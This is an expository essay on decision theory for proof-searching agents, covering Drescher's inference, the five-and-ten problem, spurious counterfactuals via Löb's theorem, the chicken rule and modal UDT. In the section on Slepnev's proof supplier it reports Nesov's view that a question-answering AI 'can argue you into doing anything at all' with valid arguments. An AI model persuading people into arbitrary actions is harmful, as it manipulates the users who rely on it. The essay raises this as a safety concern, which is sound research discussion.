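Suppose also that each agent initially expects the other to take A7. Under the stricter rule, imagining that it takes A6 gives an agent no reason to change this expectation. The agent scores A6 at 6 and A7 at 7, so it takes A7. The other agent does the same, and each gets 7.

Dai's agent instead assumes, while predicting the outcome of A6, that A6 has the higher expected utility. The other agent has the same information and payoffs, so A6 must also have the higher expected utility for that agent, which will therefore choose it. Dai's agent then scores A6 at 9, the payoff when both choose it. It could skip the reasoning about utility if both agents ran exactly the same program, but if their programs differ and both maximize expected utility, it has to infer the other's choice from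 its own reason for choosing A6.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, asked why an agent that already "knew" A6 was better would bother to predict the consequences. Dai suspected him of anthropomorphizing the procedure, since a person might skip a calculation after assuming the answer, but a program carries out its steps regardless. This is a good reply for a program that predicts and evaluates in separate routines, and passes only predictions of events from the first to the second. Withholding claims about utility in this way supplies the rule about exports that the label lacked.

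It is enough for A6 and A7, but not for the pedestrian who has yet to look at the traffic. While she predicts what will happen if she crosses, she assumes that crossing has a higher expected utility than waiting. From her record, she then predicts the same 99 percent chance of a safe road as before. This prediction is about traffic, and the prediction routine passes it on. Let a safe crossing be worth 1, getting hit −50, and waiting 0. She then scores crossing at:

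0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

That is better than waiting. But at the true odds of one half, crossing without looking is worth:

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5

The assumption has gone from the stack by the time she evaluates crossing, but the prediction she made with it is still there.

A rule for exports would therefore have to allow the prediction about the similar agent and block the one about the traffic. The right distinction seems to be that the other agent's choice depends on how agents like this one decide, while the traffic does not. But to apply it, the agent must already know which parts of the world depend on its decision, which is much of what it wanted to find out by imagining the action. Yudkowsky's own theory addresses this by deleting the links from the decision back to its causes.

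### Seeing a choice and supposing one

The agent can't treat every statement of the form "a maximizer chose A6" as hypothetical. Nesov pointed out that if the agent actually sees a similar decision process choose A6, it learns that A6 has a higher expected utility than A7. This evidence is especially useful to an agent that hasn't finished working out the expected utilities itself.

Dai disagreed. His agent follows updateless decision theory, so it picks the rule for mapping inputs to actions that does best according to its initial beliefs. He said it would not revise its beliefs after seeing another agent's computation, but would calculate the expected utility again. Nesov answered that under a good strategy, the agent would still act as if X were best after seeing a maximizer choose X. This seems right for an agent with limited time to calculate, since it would be foolish to ignore a reliable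 answer that someone else has already worked out.

An observed choice and a supposed one have different causes. If an agent chose A6 after comparing its options, its choice is evidence about them, because the comparison affected what it did. When Drescher's agent supposes that it chooses A6, no comparison has favored A6, and the agent has only decided to imagine choosing it. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 30 degrees is evidence of a warm room if the air moved the needle, but not if somebody pushed it there. One reply in the discussion objected to Drescher's inference on the same grounds, saying that the belief that A6 is best has to come from somewhere and that assuming the action gives no reason for it.

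The agent also has to apply this to other agents in the labeled world. In the world where it takes A6, it predicts that a similar agent takes A6 too. If it counted this prediction as an observation, it could infer that A6 must be best because a maximizer had chosen it. That would be Drescher's inference again, with another agent in place of itself. According to the same discussion, a copy would also choose A6 in the imagined world, but its choice need not be the best one, since nothing guarantees that the imagined world is real.

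An agent can keep track of the labeled worlds it opens, but it may not know whether it is in one somebody else opened. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's program could tell when the predictor was running it, it could take one box in that run and both boxes in reality, making the forecast wrong. To be accurate, the predictor must therefore give the program the same input it will receive in reality. A participant in the 2009 discussion concluded more generally that an agent should regard its decision as settling what it would do *if* it existed, without assuming that it does.

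### Treating the imagined self as someone else

In 2026 a researcher in MATS, an AI safety training program, suggested a different way to separate the two levels. People easily imagine doing things they are almost certain they won't do. A cook knows she won't put her hand on a hot stove, but she has a detailed idea of what would happen if she did, which is why she keeps her hand away. Perhaps an agent could imagine its own untaken actions using the same abilities it uses to predict other agents, modeling the one who takes A6 as somebody else.

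This removes the contradiction in Drescher's example. The agent imagines an outsider who faces the same seven actions and takes A6. The agent knows that it maximizes, but it doesn't know whether the outsider does. The outsider gets 6, so the agent can conclude that A6 is worth 6 without concluding anything odd about itself.

How closely the outsider should resemble the agent is less clear. In the problem with the bonus for both choosing A6, the agent needs to infer from the outsider's choice what a similar agent would do, and it can do so if the outsider chooses in the same way as the agent. But such an outsider also maximizes, so in Drescher's original example his choice of A6 would again imply that A6 was worth at least 7. If he chooses in some other way, his choice no longer implies this, but it also gives the agent no reason to expect the similar agent to take A6. The researcher admitted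 that explaining how an agent comes to treat something as external was far from trivial, and described the proposal as "merely kicking the can even further down the road".

The proposal is attractive partly because it might also explain how an agent cooperates with itself over time. Someone who sets an alarm clock has to predict how sleepy she will be in the morning, and she may make that prediction in much the same way as she would predict another person. A related post, *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, treats versions of an agent at different times as separate players in a game. Its example is Dean, who regards himself as hardworking and stays up late to work. He would get more done if he slept, but he doesn't trust tomorrow's Dean to use the rest well.

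An agent that models its other selves as outsiders can no longer assume they will cooperate, and this distrust can persist even when every version predicts the others correctly. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0, 1 or 2 each day, and each day's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the previous day's. Each day's version takes 1 if all earlier versions did, and 0 otherwise. Taking 1 every day is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. A version that takes 2 gets only 2, because all its successors then take 0. It therefore takes 1, although taking 2 every day would be worth 20. The low estimate for taking 2 is not a spurious counterfactual, since the later versions really would respond that way.

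The same problem arises between versions of an agent in different possible situations. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) uses the example of mutually assured destruction. A country that has already been attacked may gain nothing by retaliating, but a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. The threat benefits the version that is never attacked but harms the version that would have to carry it out. The post tentatively defines a "decision point" as a set of situations in which a player's versions choose together to get the best outcome in only some of those situations. On this definition, the attacked and unattacked versions can form an alliance to support the threat. According to the post, the definition does not yet explain which such alliances make sense as solutions to a game.

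## The five-and-ten problem: a proof-searching agent that takes the smaller bill

After an agent imagines taking an action, it keeps a conditional of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff." It could choose by comparing these conditionals, and avoid relying on wild guesses by accepting only those it can prove. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a program of this kind in 2010, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. It handles Newcomb's problem well, but a closely similar program, offered the five and the ten, proves that taking the ten would bring nothing and takes the five.

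Slepnev's agent program A reads the world program U and searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of sentences of the form "if A() = a then U() = u". It then takes the action with the highest u it has found. In Newcomb's problem it quickly proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one box. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. Even if the predictor runs a differently written program, the agent can work out that the program returns the same value as A, provided this is provable.

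The design guarantees a correct payoff only for the action the agent takes. Suppose it takes action a after proving "if A() = a then U() = u". Then "A() = a" is true, and since PA proves only truths, the payoff is u. For every other action, the "if" part is false, so the conditional is true whatever payoff it contains. The agent therefore compares the correct payoff for the action it takes with payoffs for other actions that may be meaningless.

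An agent that finishes its search and keeps the highest figure for each action has some protection against misleading proofs. If it could easily prove that it won't take the ten, it could prove just as easily that the ten would bring a million. It would then take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. An agent that stops at the first proof favoring one action lacks this protection. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that misleading proofs are a danger for proof-searching agents.

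### The derivation

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a simpler agent. The world program is the one given earlier for the two bills. The agent program is:

```
A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        for x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof with x > y turns up:  return 5
    else:                            return 10
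```

This program looks sensible. It takes the ten by default and takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more. Since the five does not pay more, one would expect the search to fail.

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then A finds a proof with x > y, since 5 > 0, and returns 5 (from A's code).
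3. So U returns 5 (from U's code), and the first half of S is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry out the same reasoning. PA therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. So A finds a proof with x > y and takes the five.

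A searches for only a limited time, so the assumption in line 1 should strictly be that there is a proof short enough for A to find. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers this case if the limit is large enough.

PA's proof of S is sound, and S is true. The agent takes the five and gets five dollars, and the conditional about the ten holds because the agent doesn't take it. The mistake is in how the program uses S. It treats "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about the ten-dollar bill. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten brings nothing, but this is provable because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

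Searching longer for a proof doesn't help. An agent that stops early finds no proof and takes the ten, while one that searches long enough always takes the five. Experience doesn't help either, because an agent that never takes the ten never sees what it would have received.

### Why the same argument does not favor the ten

Several commenters on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the same material, asked why Löb's theorem couldn't equally well lead A to take the ten. Let T be "if A() = 5 then U() = 0, and if A() = 10 then U() = 10". If A took the ten, T would be true, so it might seem that PA could prove T and A would then take the ten.

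A proof of S makes A return 5, but a proof of T doesn't make A do anything. As one reader, Eigil Rischel, noted, A returns 10 only if it finds no proof with x > y. To get from "T is provable" to "A returns 10", PA would also have to prove that S has no proof. S and T together imply that A returns neither 5 nor 10, so PA could prove both only if it were inconsistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it can't rule out a proof of S this way.

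Demski agreed that the asymmetry comes entirely from the program. If the code searched first for a proof that the ten pays more, the same reasoning would make the agent take the ten. That choice would be correct, but it would result from the search order rather than the values of the bills.

The default action is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013) compares three kinds of agent. A maximizer compares the payoffs of all its actions, so it needs figures for actions it won't take. A satisficer only looks for an action that it can prove is good enough. If it demands at least 7 dollars, it can't be led to take the five, because it would first have to prove "if I take the five, I get at least 7", and taking the five would make that sentence false. Satisficers avoid the problem because they use a conditional only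 about the action they then take.

The problem also affects agents that, unlike idealized maximizers, don't need to prove that an action is the best possible, which real agents can rarely do. Fallenstein's third kind of agent, the "meliorizer", has a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves that another action is better. This is a natural design for a cautious machine, but to compare the two actions, the agent has to work out what the fallback would yield, even though it won't take the fallback if it finds the proof. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer with the ten as its fallback.

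### The relation to Drescher's inference

LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, has used one name for two different mistakes. Its entry *5 and 10* first describes Drescher's inference with banknotes, in which a money-optimizer concludes that the five must be worth more than the ten. It then describes a second version, in which the problem arises because the agent knows that a counterfactual is false.

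In Drescher's example, the agent overrates the action it imagines because it supposes that it has chosen it and believes that it chooses well. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example underrates an action because it can prove that it doesn't take that action. Both agents treat a fact about their own choice as a fact about an action's value. The first agent breaks the principle, stated in the post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, that a counterfactual shouldn't make a choice look wise only because a wise agent made it. The second agent needs the companion principle that an action shouldn't look bad only because the agent rejects it.

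Drescher's agent has to believe that it maximizes in order to make its mistake, while A in the derivation above has no beliefs about whether it maximizes. The proof uses only the fact that A acts on proofs of a certain form, which anyone can read in its code.

The agents also differ in whether they can detect their mistake. If Drescher's agent takes A6 because it expects at least 7, it gets 6 and can see that something went wrong. The agent that takes the five gets the five dollars it expected. Its only bad prediction was about the ten, and nothing it observes will contradict that prediction. LessWrong includes this feature in its definition of spurious counterfactuals, which it describes as low evaluations that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

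### Slepnev's proof supplier

In Demski and Garrabrant's example the agent misleads itself. Slepnev had earlier shown that an agent can also go wrong by trusting valid proofs from elsewhere. Two participants in the 2012 discussion, Vladimir Nesov and a user called orthonormal, had asked for a precise version of Fallenstein's worry. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, answered with an agent that receives a proof as input, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family to which his 2010 agent belongs.)

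His first attempt failed for an interesting reason. The proof P had to be about what A does when given P, so P would have had to contain a description of itself along with everything else in the proof, and no proof is long enough for that. Slepnev got around this by adding a short program Q that generates the proof. The proof can then mention Q instead of quoting itself:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
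    else:           return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u, and
         if A(Q()) is not a then U() is at most u":
            return a
    else:  decide in some other way
```

Action 1 gives a utility of 5, and any other action gives 10. The agent checks that a proof is valid and accepts it only if it shows that an action is at least as good as all the others. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) is not 1 then U() is at most 5". Slepnev defines Q as the program that searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof.

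If X is provable, Q finds the proof and passes it to A. The proof is valid, so A returns 1 and U returns 5. The first half of X is therefore true, and the second half is true because A returned 1. We can formalize this reasoning in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and A takes action 1 and gets 5 dollars when it could have had 10.

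A checked the proof carefully, and more checking would not have helped, because the proof contains no error. Slepnev concluded that an agent of this type can't safely accept valid mathematical arguments from just any source, because valid arguments can make it take arbitrary actions.

Nesov thought Q was dangerous because of the proofs it ignores. An ordinary search accepts the first proof it finds, which may be the obvious one that action 1 is worse. Q skips that proof and keeps searching for its target proof, which exists because the agent will act on it. Nesov drew a lesson from this about AI systems that only answer questions, which some people regard as a safe design. He wrote that such a system "can argue you into doing anything at all" if you take its answers seriously.

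The construction is limited because it needs a Q built to mislead. Orthonormal asked whether a hostile world program could also mislead an agent that searches for proofs itself, in order of length, and acts on the first suitable one. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader tried several times to write such a world program, but Slepnev found gaps in the attempts. One attempt needed PA to prove that if X is provable, the agent acts on X, but the agent might find a different suitable proof before it reaches X. This can't happen when Q controls the search.

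### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit to a slight cheat in their program, which requires a proof only for the five. A fairer program would look for any proof about what the two actions pay and then take the better one. The search order matters for this program too. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the non-spurious proof is very short and uses only one line of U for each bill.

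*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes an agent that knows its own search order. The agent has an oracle that correctly answers whether any given sentence is provable, so proof length no longer matters. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

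Benson-Tilsen shows that the stored payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the oracle confirms a false payoff for some action, then PA proves both that payoff and the true one, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the action. Every payoff is then provable for that action, and the agent stores the one it tried first. For the two bills, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs and ties going to the ten, his theorem gives these results:

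| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | Five |
| 0 | 0 | Ten |
| Any | 5 or 10 | Ten |

The first row is the five-and-ten problem. The agent asks whether taking the ten yields $0 before it asks whether taking it yields $10, and the oracle answers yes to the first question. In the second row, the agent correctly takes the ten, but only because of a spurious proof about the five. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the five, the agent stores a payoff of 0 for the five. The ten has a stored payoff of 0 or 10, so the agent takes it, by the tie-break if both payoffs are 0. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent doesn't take the five, so the agent stores 0 for it.

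The argument requires PA to prove facts about the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen marks the steps where the argument goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof", and says these steps can't hold in general. If they did, the same reasoning could prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses this to object to the whole puzzle. If the agent stops at the first proof that favors either bill, it can't show that a proof of S would make it take the five, because a proof favoring the ten might come earlier. If it looks only for a proof of S, the argument works, but the programmer has built an agent that can never get more than five dollars. The objection is sound for agents that stop at the first proof favoring either bill and don't know the order in which they search proofs. It doesn't apply to Demski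 and Garrabrant's agent, which ignores proofs favoring the ten but still takes the ten when its search fails. One commenter replied that the problem isn't tied to any one program, and that the question is what an agent could be thinking in the world where it takes the five, and what it should infer from that in the world where it takes the ten.

According to *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, the agent will probably find the correct proof first in simple cases, but a spurious one becomes more likely as the universe gets more complicated. Slepnev explains why with an example in which U runs a long calculation before returning 10 in its better branch. The correct proof has to trace the whole calculation to establish that the branch returns 10. The spurious proof hardly changes, because it skips the calculation and uses only the fact that the agent won't take that branch.

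So a programmer could cause the problem with a harmless-looking decision, such as having the program first try the actions whose payoffs seem easiest to prove. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same program might reject it because of a spurious proof, but the choice would be correct. Someone testing the program on such cases would see it choose well each time.

A spurious counterfactual can have a shorter proof than a genuine one, although Garrabrant once conjectured roughly the opposite. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes such a case. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, up to some length limit n, that action 1 would yield 10. PA is consistent, so 10 seems the right answer. But PA has a short proof that action 1 would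 yield 0, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that it would yield 10 must be longer than n, since a shorter one would make the agent take action 1. The short proof reasons from the action back to the search that must have caused it, as Beth reasoned from Smith's jump back to a net.

### An agent that is only 95 percent sure

No real agent is certain what situation it is in, and a common reply to the problem is that a little uncertainty would break the proof. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that is 95 percent confident it faces the two bills can still have the usual problem when it reasons about the case in which it does face them.

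Suppose that the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that both bills are counterfeit and worth nothing. Then the honest expected values are:

- five: 0.95 × 5 = $4.75
- ten: 0.95 × 10 = $9.50

S can be restricted to "if the bills are real, taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0". If this is provable and the agent acts on it, the agent values the ten at 0.95 × 0 = 0 and takes the five for an expected $4.75. As before, taking the five makes the restricted sentence true, and Löb's theorem applies.

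The remaining 5 percent can break the argument only if it gives the agent a strong enough reason to take the ten. Suppose that, instead of the ten possibly being counterfeit, there is a 5 percent chance that it is a collector's item and the five is worthless. The collector's item would have to be worth more than $95, because 0.05 × 95 = 4.75. This uncertainty would change the agent's decision by making the ten more valuable, but it would not improve the agent's reasoning about actions it doesn't take.

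Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined an agent that maximizes expected utility using probabilities that a separate module assigns to conditionals. Action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a malicious module assigns 99 percent probability to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, and both conditionals turn out to be true. The reader had once hoped to identify good modules by penalizing those that assign high probability to false statements, but this module would escape the penalty.

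Making the agent uncertain about its own action looks more promising, since the spurious proof depends on the agent not taking the ten. A commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that the agent always reserve an infinitely small probability for each action and ignore any proof that rules one out. Garrabrant replied with an example in which the agent has a twin with the same code and the same two bills, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the ten. If the agent proves that the twin will do whatever it does, its payoff is 5 + 5p, which favors the ten. But if it can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the five, its payoff is 5 − 5p, which favors the five. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas falls back on the five. The twin then does the same, which completes the proof that it takes the five.

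Gurkenglas answered that the twin has the same tiny amount of doubt, so the agent can't prove what the twin will do. This seems right for an exact twin. Garrabrant objected more broadly that the proposal relies on a boundary between the agent and its environment, which the programmer draws in advance and could draw in the wrong place. Doubts that come from faulty hardware, or from deliberately trying actions at random, raise other difficulties.

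### Is the material conditional to blame?

The whole derivation depends on line 4, where "if" is a material conditional. Few people would use "if" that way when choosing between banknotes. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, one reader argued that the whole problem is that people substituted the "if" of logic for the "if" of counterfactuals so that they could reuse systems for finding proofs. The substitution works impressively well up to a point, and it is not surprising that it eventually fails. Almost any other system would avoid this bug, so avoiding it is little evidence that a system is good.

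The post's author replied that other theories have trouble with the two bills too. An evidential agent runs into the 0/0 described earlier. A causal agent gets the right answer, but by imagining a world where its body does something that the laws of physics forbid. If a demon were ready to destroy the universe whenever it saw a violation of physics, it should make no difference to anyone's choice, because violations never happen. Yet the causal agent would expect every alternative to end in disaster. The reader conceded that the problem was broader than they had realized, but still thought it hard only within systems vulnerable to it.

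A reader who blames the material conditional is right about where this derivation goes wrong, but has to supply another conditional in its place, because an agent can't compare two bills without some way of working out what taking the other one would bring. The replacement also has to keep what made the material conditional attractive. Benson-Tilsen notes that one could evaluate actions correctly in his setting by asking what other programs would earn in the agent's place. He keeps the material conditional because he wants to study agents that use logical deduction to recognize copies of themselves, as Slepnev's agent does in Newcomb's problem.

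Ian Televan, a reader of *Decision Theory*, proposed another way to work out the payoffs of the two bills. The method pairs the agent's program with a second version whose outputs are swapped, and accepts only payoffs that are correct for both. Because one version takes the five and the other takes the ten, the payoff assigned to each bill has to match what the version taking it receives. Only "5 for the five and 10 for the ten" meets that condition. Televan wasn't sure when, if ever, the method would generalize. Demski pointed out that an agent could also solve the problem by reasoning only about its environment and ignoring what it knows about its own code, but that this requires a boundary between agent and environment, which he wanted to do without.

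Televan also questioned whether the program had failed, since nobody had written it to find the action with the highest payoff. Demski replied that the test of a design is whether it does well, and that someone unaware of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident; people had once seriously proposed something like it. Televan thought he avoided the contradiction by being "selectively blind" to certain details when he imagined acting differently. Demski found this plausible as a description of how people choose, but said it is difficult to formalize the blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

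## The agent that does whatever it is proved not to do

A proof-searching agent can end up with the five-dollar bill because it can prove that it won't take the ten. Vladimir Nesov proposed making such proofs impossible. Before his agent compares any payoffs, it checks whether its logic proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. A sound logic (one that proves only truths) therefore can't prove that the agent won't take an action, since the agent would respond by taking it. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. It is now known as the chicken rule.

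Nesov worked out the rule in the spring of 2011. That December, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he and Slepnev combined it with an oracle for provability, which no real computer could implement. Soares and Fallenstein later described two attempts to formalize reasoning about logically impossible suppositions, one based on proof search and the other on causal graphs.

### The agent and its two lemmas

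The agent program is:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() is not a":  return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that PA proves
            "if A() = a then U() = u"
        if there is none:  give up
    return the action with the highest u found
```

In Newcomb's problem, A returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. Two lemmas establish what this agent does.

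PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" (Lemma 1). The first conditional follows because if A() = 1, the world program puts the million in the opaque box and returns its contents. The second follows because if A() = 2, the program leaves the opaque box empty and returns 0 + 1,000. Neither proof uses the code of A.

Lemma 2 is that PA, if sound, proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42". U can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that A() is not 1. The agent's opening check would find this proof, and the agent would return 1. If the agent checked action 2 first and found a proof against that too, it would return 2. Either way, PA would have proved something false.

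The agent therefore finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both. It takes one box and gets the million. Similar proofs work for the two bills and for a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent.

### Why the agent can't foresee its choice

The rule blocks the derivation that led the earlier agent to take the five. PA proves that taking the ten would bring ten dollars. If it also proved that taking the ten would bring nothing, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. An agent that checks the ten first would then take it.

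More generally, PA can no longer prove a conditional merely by disproving its "if" part. To prove "if A() = 2 then U() = 0" this way, PA would have to prove that A() is not 2, which it can't do. It can't prove "A() = 1" either, since that would imply that A() is not 2. A does return 1, as the two lemmas show, but the agent can't repeat the argument for lemma 2, because that argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself.

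The oracle is essential here. If an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returns by tracing each step. PA can't trace the oracle's answers this way, so the agent can be deterministic without PA being able to prove what it does.

This also gives "optimal" a meaning it lacked before. The maximum proof length in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* was arbitrary, and comparing true conditionals couldn't show which action was best. For the new agent, an action is optimal if PA proves a payoff for each action and that action's payoff is the highest. The agent takes the optimal action when there is one.

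The definition depends on the agent's logic. A stronger logic that could prove "A() = 1" would also prove that taking both boxes yields nothing and that it yields a billion, so it would give no usable ranking. The definition also gives no answer when PA proves no payoff for some action, in which case Slepnev has the agent "break down and cry". A reader suggested scoring such actions at zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call the result optimal. He noted that these cases often arise in games where the players have different payoffs.

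### Whether an agent needs the rule

Benson-Tilsen's agent has no chicken rule and stores the first payoff that PA proves for each action. He proved that a search order guarantees the best available payoff in every problem of this type if and only if it starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any the agent could receive.

Suppose the agent always begins by checking whether an action would bring an infinite payoff. PA can confirm this only by proving that the agent won't take the action. The agent would then store infinity for that action and would have to take either it or another action for which it had stored infinity. But PA would have proved that the agent takes none of these actions, so PA would be unsound. If PA is sound, then, beginning with infinity rules out such proofs, as the chicken rule does.

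Later in 2014, Benson-Tilsen gave a more general argument that covers agents with many different ways of using the oracle's answers. For the two bills, imagine an agent that takes the five whenever the oracle confirms every possible payoff for the ten:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the ten.
2. Then PA proves every conditional about taking the ten, so the oracle confirms every payoff for it.
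3. So the agent takes the five (from its code).
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent does not take the ten, then the agent does not take the ten".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the ten.

The derivation does not depend on the value of the ten, so the agent would refuse a million in its place. To do well in every simple problem, an agent must be prepared to take an action when it learns that it provably won't take it. The argument requires PA to prove some payoff for each action, which it often does not when several agents with oracles interact.

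Benson-Tilsen was unhappy with this conclusion because an agent that follows the rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he wasn't sure the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small. He hoped for a theory of how to reason without knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs, which might make the rule unnecessary.

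### Two agents that check in different orders

The agent checks its actions one at a time, and in 2013 a LessWrong user called Karl showed that the order can matter a great deal. He considered two agents in a prisoner's dilemma that differ only in this order. One first checks whether PA proves that it won't defect, and the other first checks whether PA proves that it won't cooperate. Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself. But when they play each other, the agent that checks defection first finds no payoff for defecting and gives up.

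Karl's argument uses models of PA, which are structures in which PA's axioms hold. Whatever PA proves is true in every model. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but since PA can't prove its own consistency, there are also models in which "PA is inconsistent" holds. In such a model every sentence counts as provable, so each agent takes the action it checks first. One defects and gets 5, while the other cooperates and gets 0.

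For the defect-first agent, then, 5 is the only payoff PA could prove for defecting, and for the cooperate-first agent, 0 is the only payoff PA could prove for cooperating. If PA did prove that defecting brings 5, the defect-first agent would defect, since 5 is the highest payoff in the game, and it would have to get 5. This requires the cooperate-first agent to cooperate, which it won't do for a payoff of 0. So PA proves no payoff for defecting, and the defect-first agent is stuck.

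Slepnev replied that he had claimed the result only for identical agents. He thought the theory was essentially for a single player that looks for exact logical copies of itself, and that games between different players probably need a new idea. This is a fair defense of the theorem, but a harmless-looking edit to one copy is enough to take a problem outside its scope.

When the agent evaluates an action it won't take, it considers what U returns in the strange models where it does take that action. In those models, it takes the action only because PA "proves" that it won't. This makes the agent vulnerable to problems whose payoffs depend on whether its logic is sound, such as the later Troll Bridge puzzle.

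### Looking for the best provable payoff

The 2011 agent accepts any payoff that PA proves for an action, so a single spurious proof could make it pass up the ten. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), Slepnev describes an agent that instead checks every combination of action and outcome, then takes the action for which PA proves the best outcome. This agent needs no explicit chicken rule.

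In the two-bills problem, PA proves that taking the ten brings ten dollars, whatever else it proves, so the highest payoff on the agent's list is at least 10. When the agent takes an action because of that payoff, it makes the "if" part of the conditional true, so it must receive the payoff. The agent therefore gets ten dollars, which it can do only by taking the ten.

Spurious conditionals can still appear on the list. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the ten, PA can prove that it takes the ten, and therefore that taking the five would also bring 10. This conditional is harmless, and as a reader of Slepnev's post observed, an agent has to eliminate "only the malignant ones". The rule is still implicit, because if PA proved that the agent won't take an action, it would also prove that the action brings the best possible outcome, which would give the agent a reason to take it.

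This design is called modal UDT, because we can write the agent as a formula of provability logic, the branch of modal logic that deals with □. In the simplest case, the action is a sentence A that can be true or false, and the agent wants another sentence O to be true:

A ↔ □(A → O)

So A is true exactly when PA proves that O is true if A is. If O is the same sentence as A, then PA proves "if A then A", so A and O are both true. If O is "not A", then A is true only if PA proves "if A then not A", which amounts to proving "not A". A sound logic can't prove "not A" when A is true, so A is false and O is again true. The agent finds the right action in both cases. For any problem we can write in provability logic, an ordinary program can work out what such an agent does, without an oracle.

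Benja Fallenstein also proved that modal UDT can get the best available outcome on a large class of problems, those where PA can prove that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes and not on how it decides. For each such problem, there is a true axiom that makes this possible when added to PA. A strong enough statement that PA is consistent will do. But no single axiom of this kind works for every problem, and the method needs a finite list of actions and outcomes. An agent that scores actions by conditional probability might still benefit from the chicken rule, which keeps it from proving that it won't take an action and then dividing by zero.

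### Searching with limited time

Karl had already proposed a similar agent without an oracle in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012). It spends a fixed time looking for proofs of the form "if A() = a then U() is at least u", and takes the action with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem, given enough time, it proves that taking one box pays at least a million. The action it chooses must then have a proven minimum of at least a million, and that minimum must hold because the agent actually takes the action, so it takes one box.

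The design works because a spurious lower bound can only make an action look too good. A reader suggested that the agent also prove upper bounds, and stop once the ranges for its actions no longer overlapped. Karl replied that this would bring back the original problem. If the agent quickly proved that it would not take one box, it could prove that taking one box pays between 0 and 0. It would then take both boxes for a payoff between 1,000 and 1,000.

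Karl's agent gives up a principled stopping point, and with too little time it may stop before it has proved anything about the million. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter proposed a stronger oracle that would let the agent look through every provable lower bound and report an error if there was no highest one. Karl showed that this fails too. Suppose PA proves that the agent reports an error. Then PA proves that the agent takes no action, so PA proves every lower bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, so the agent reports an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent reports an error.

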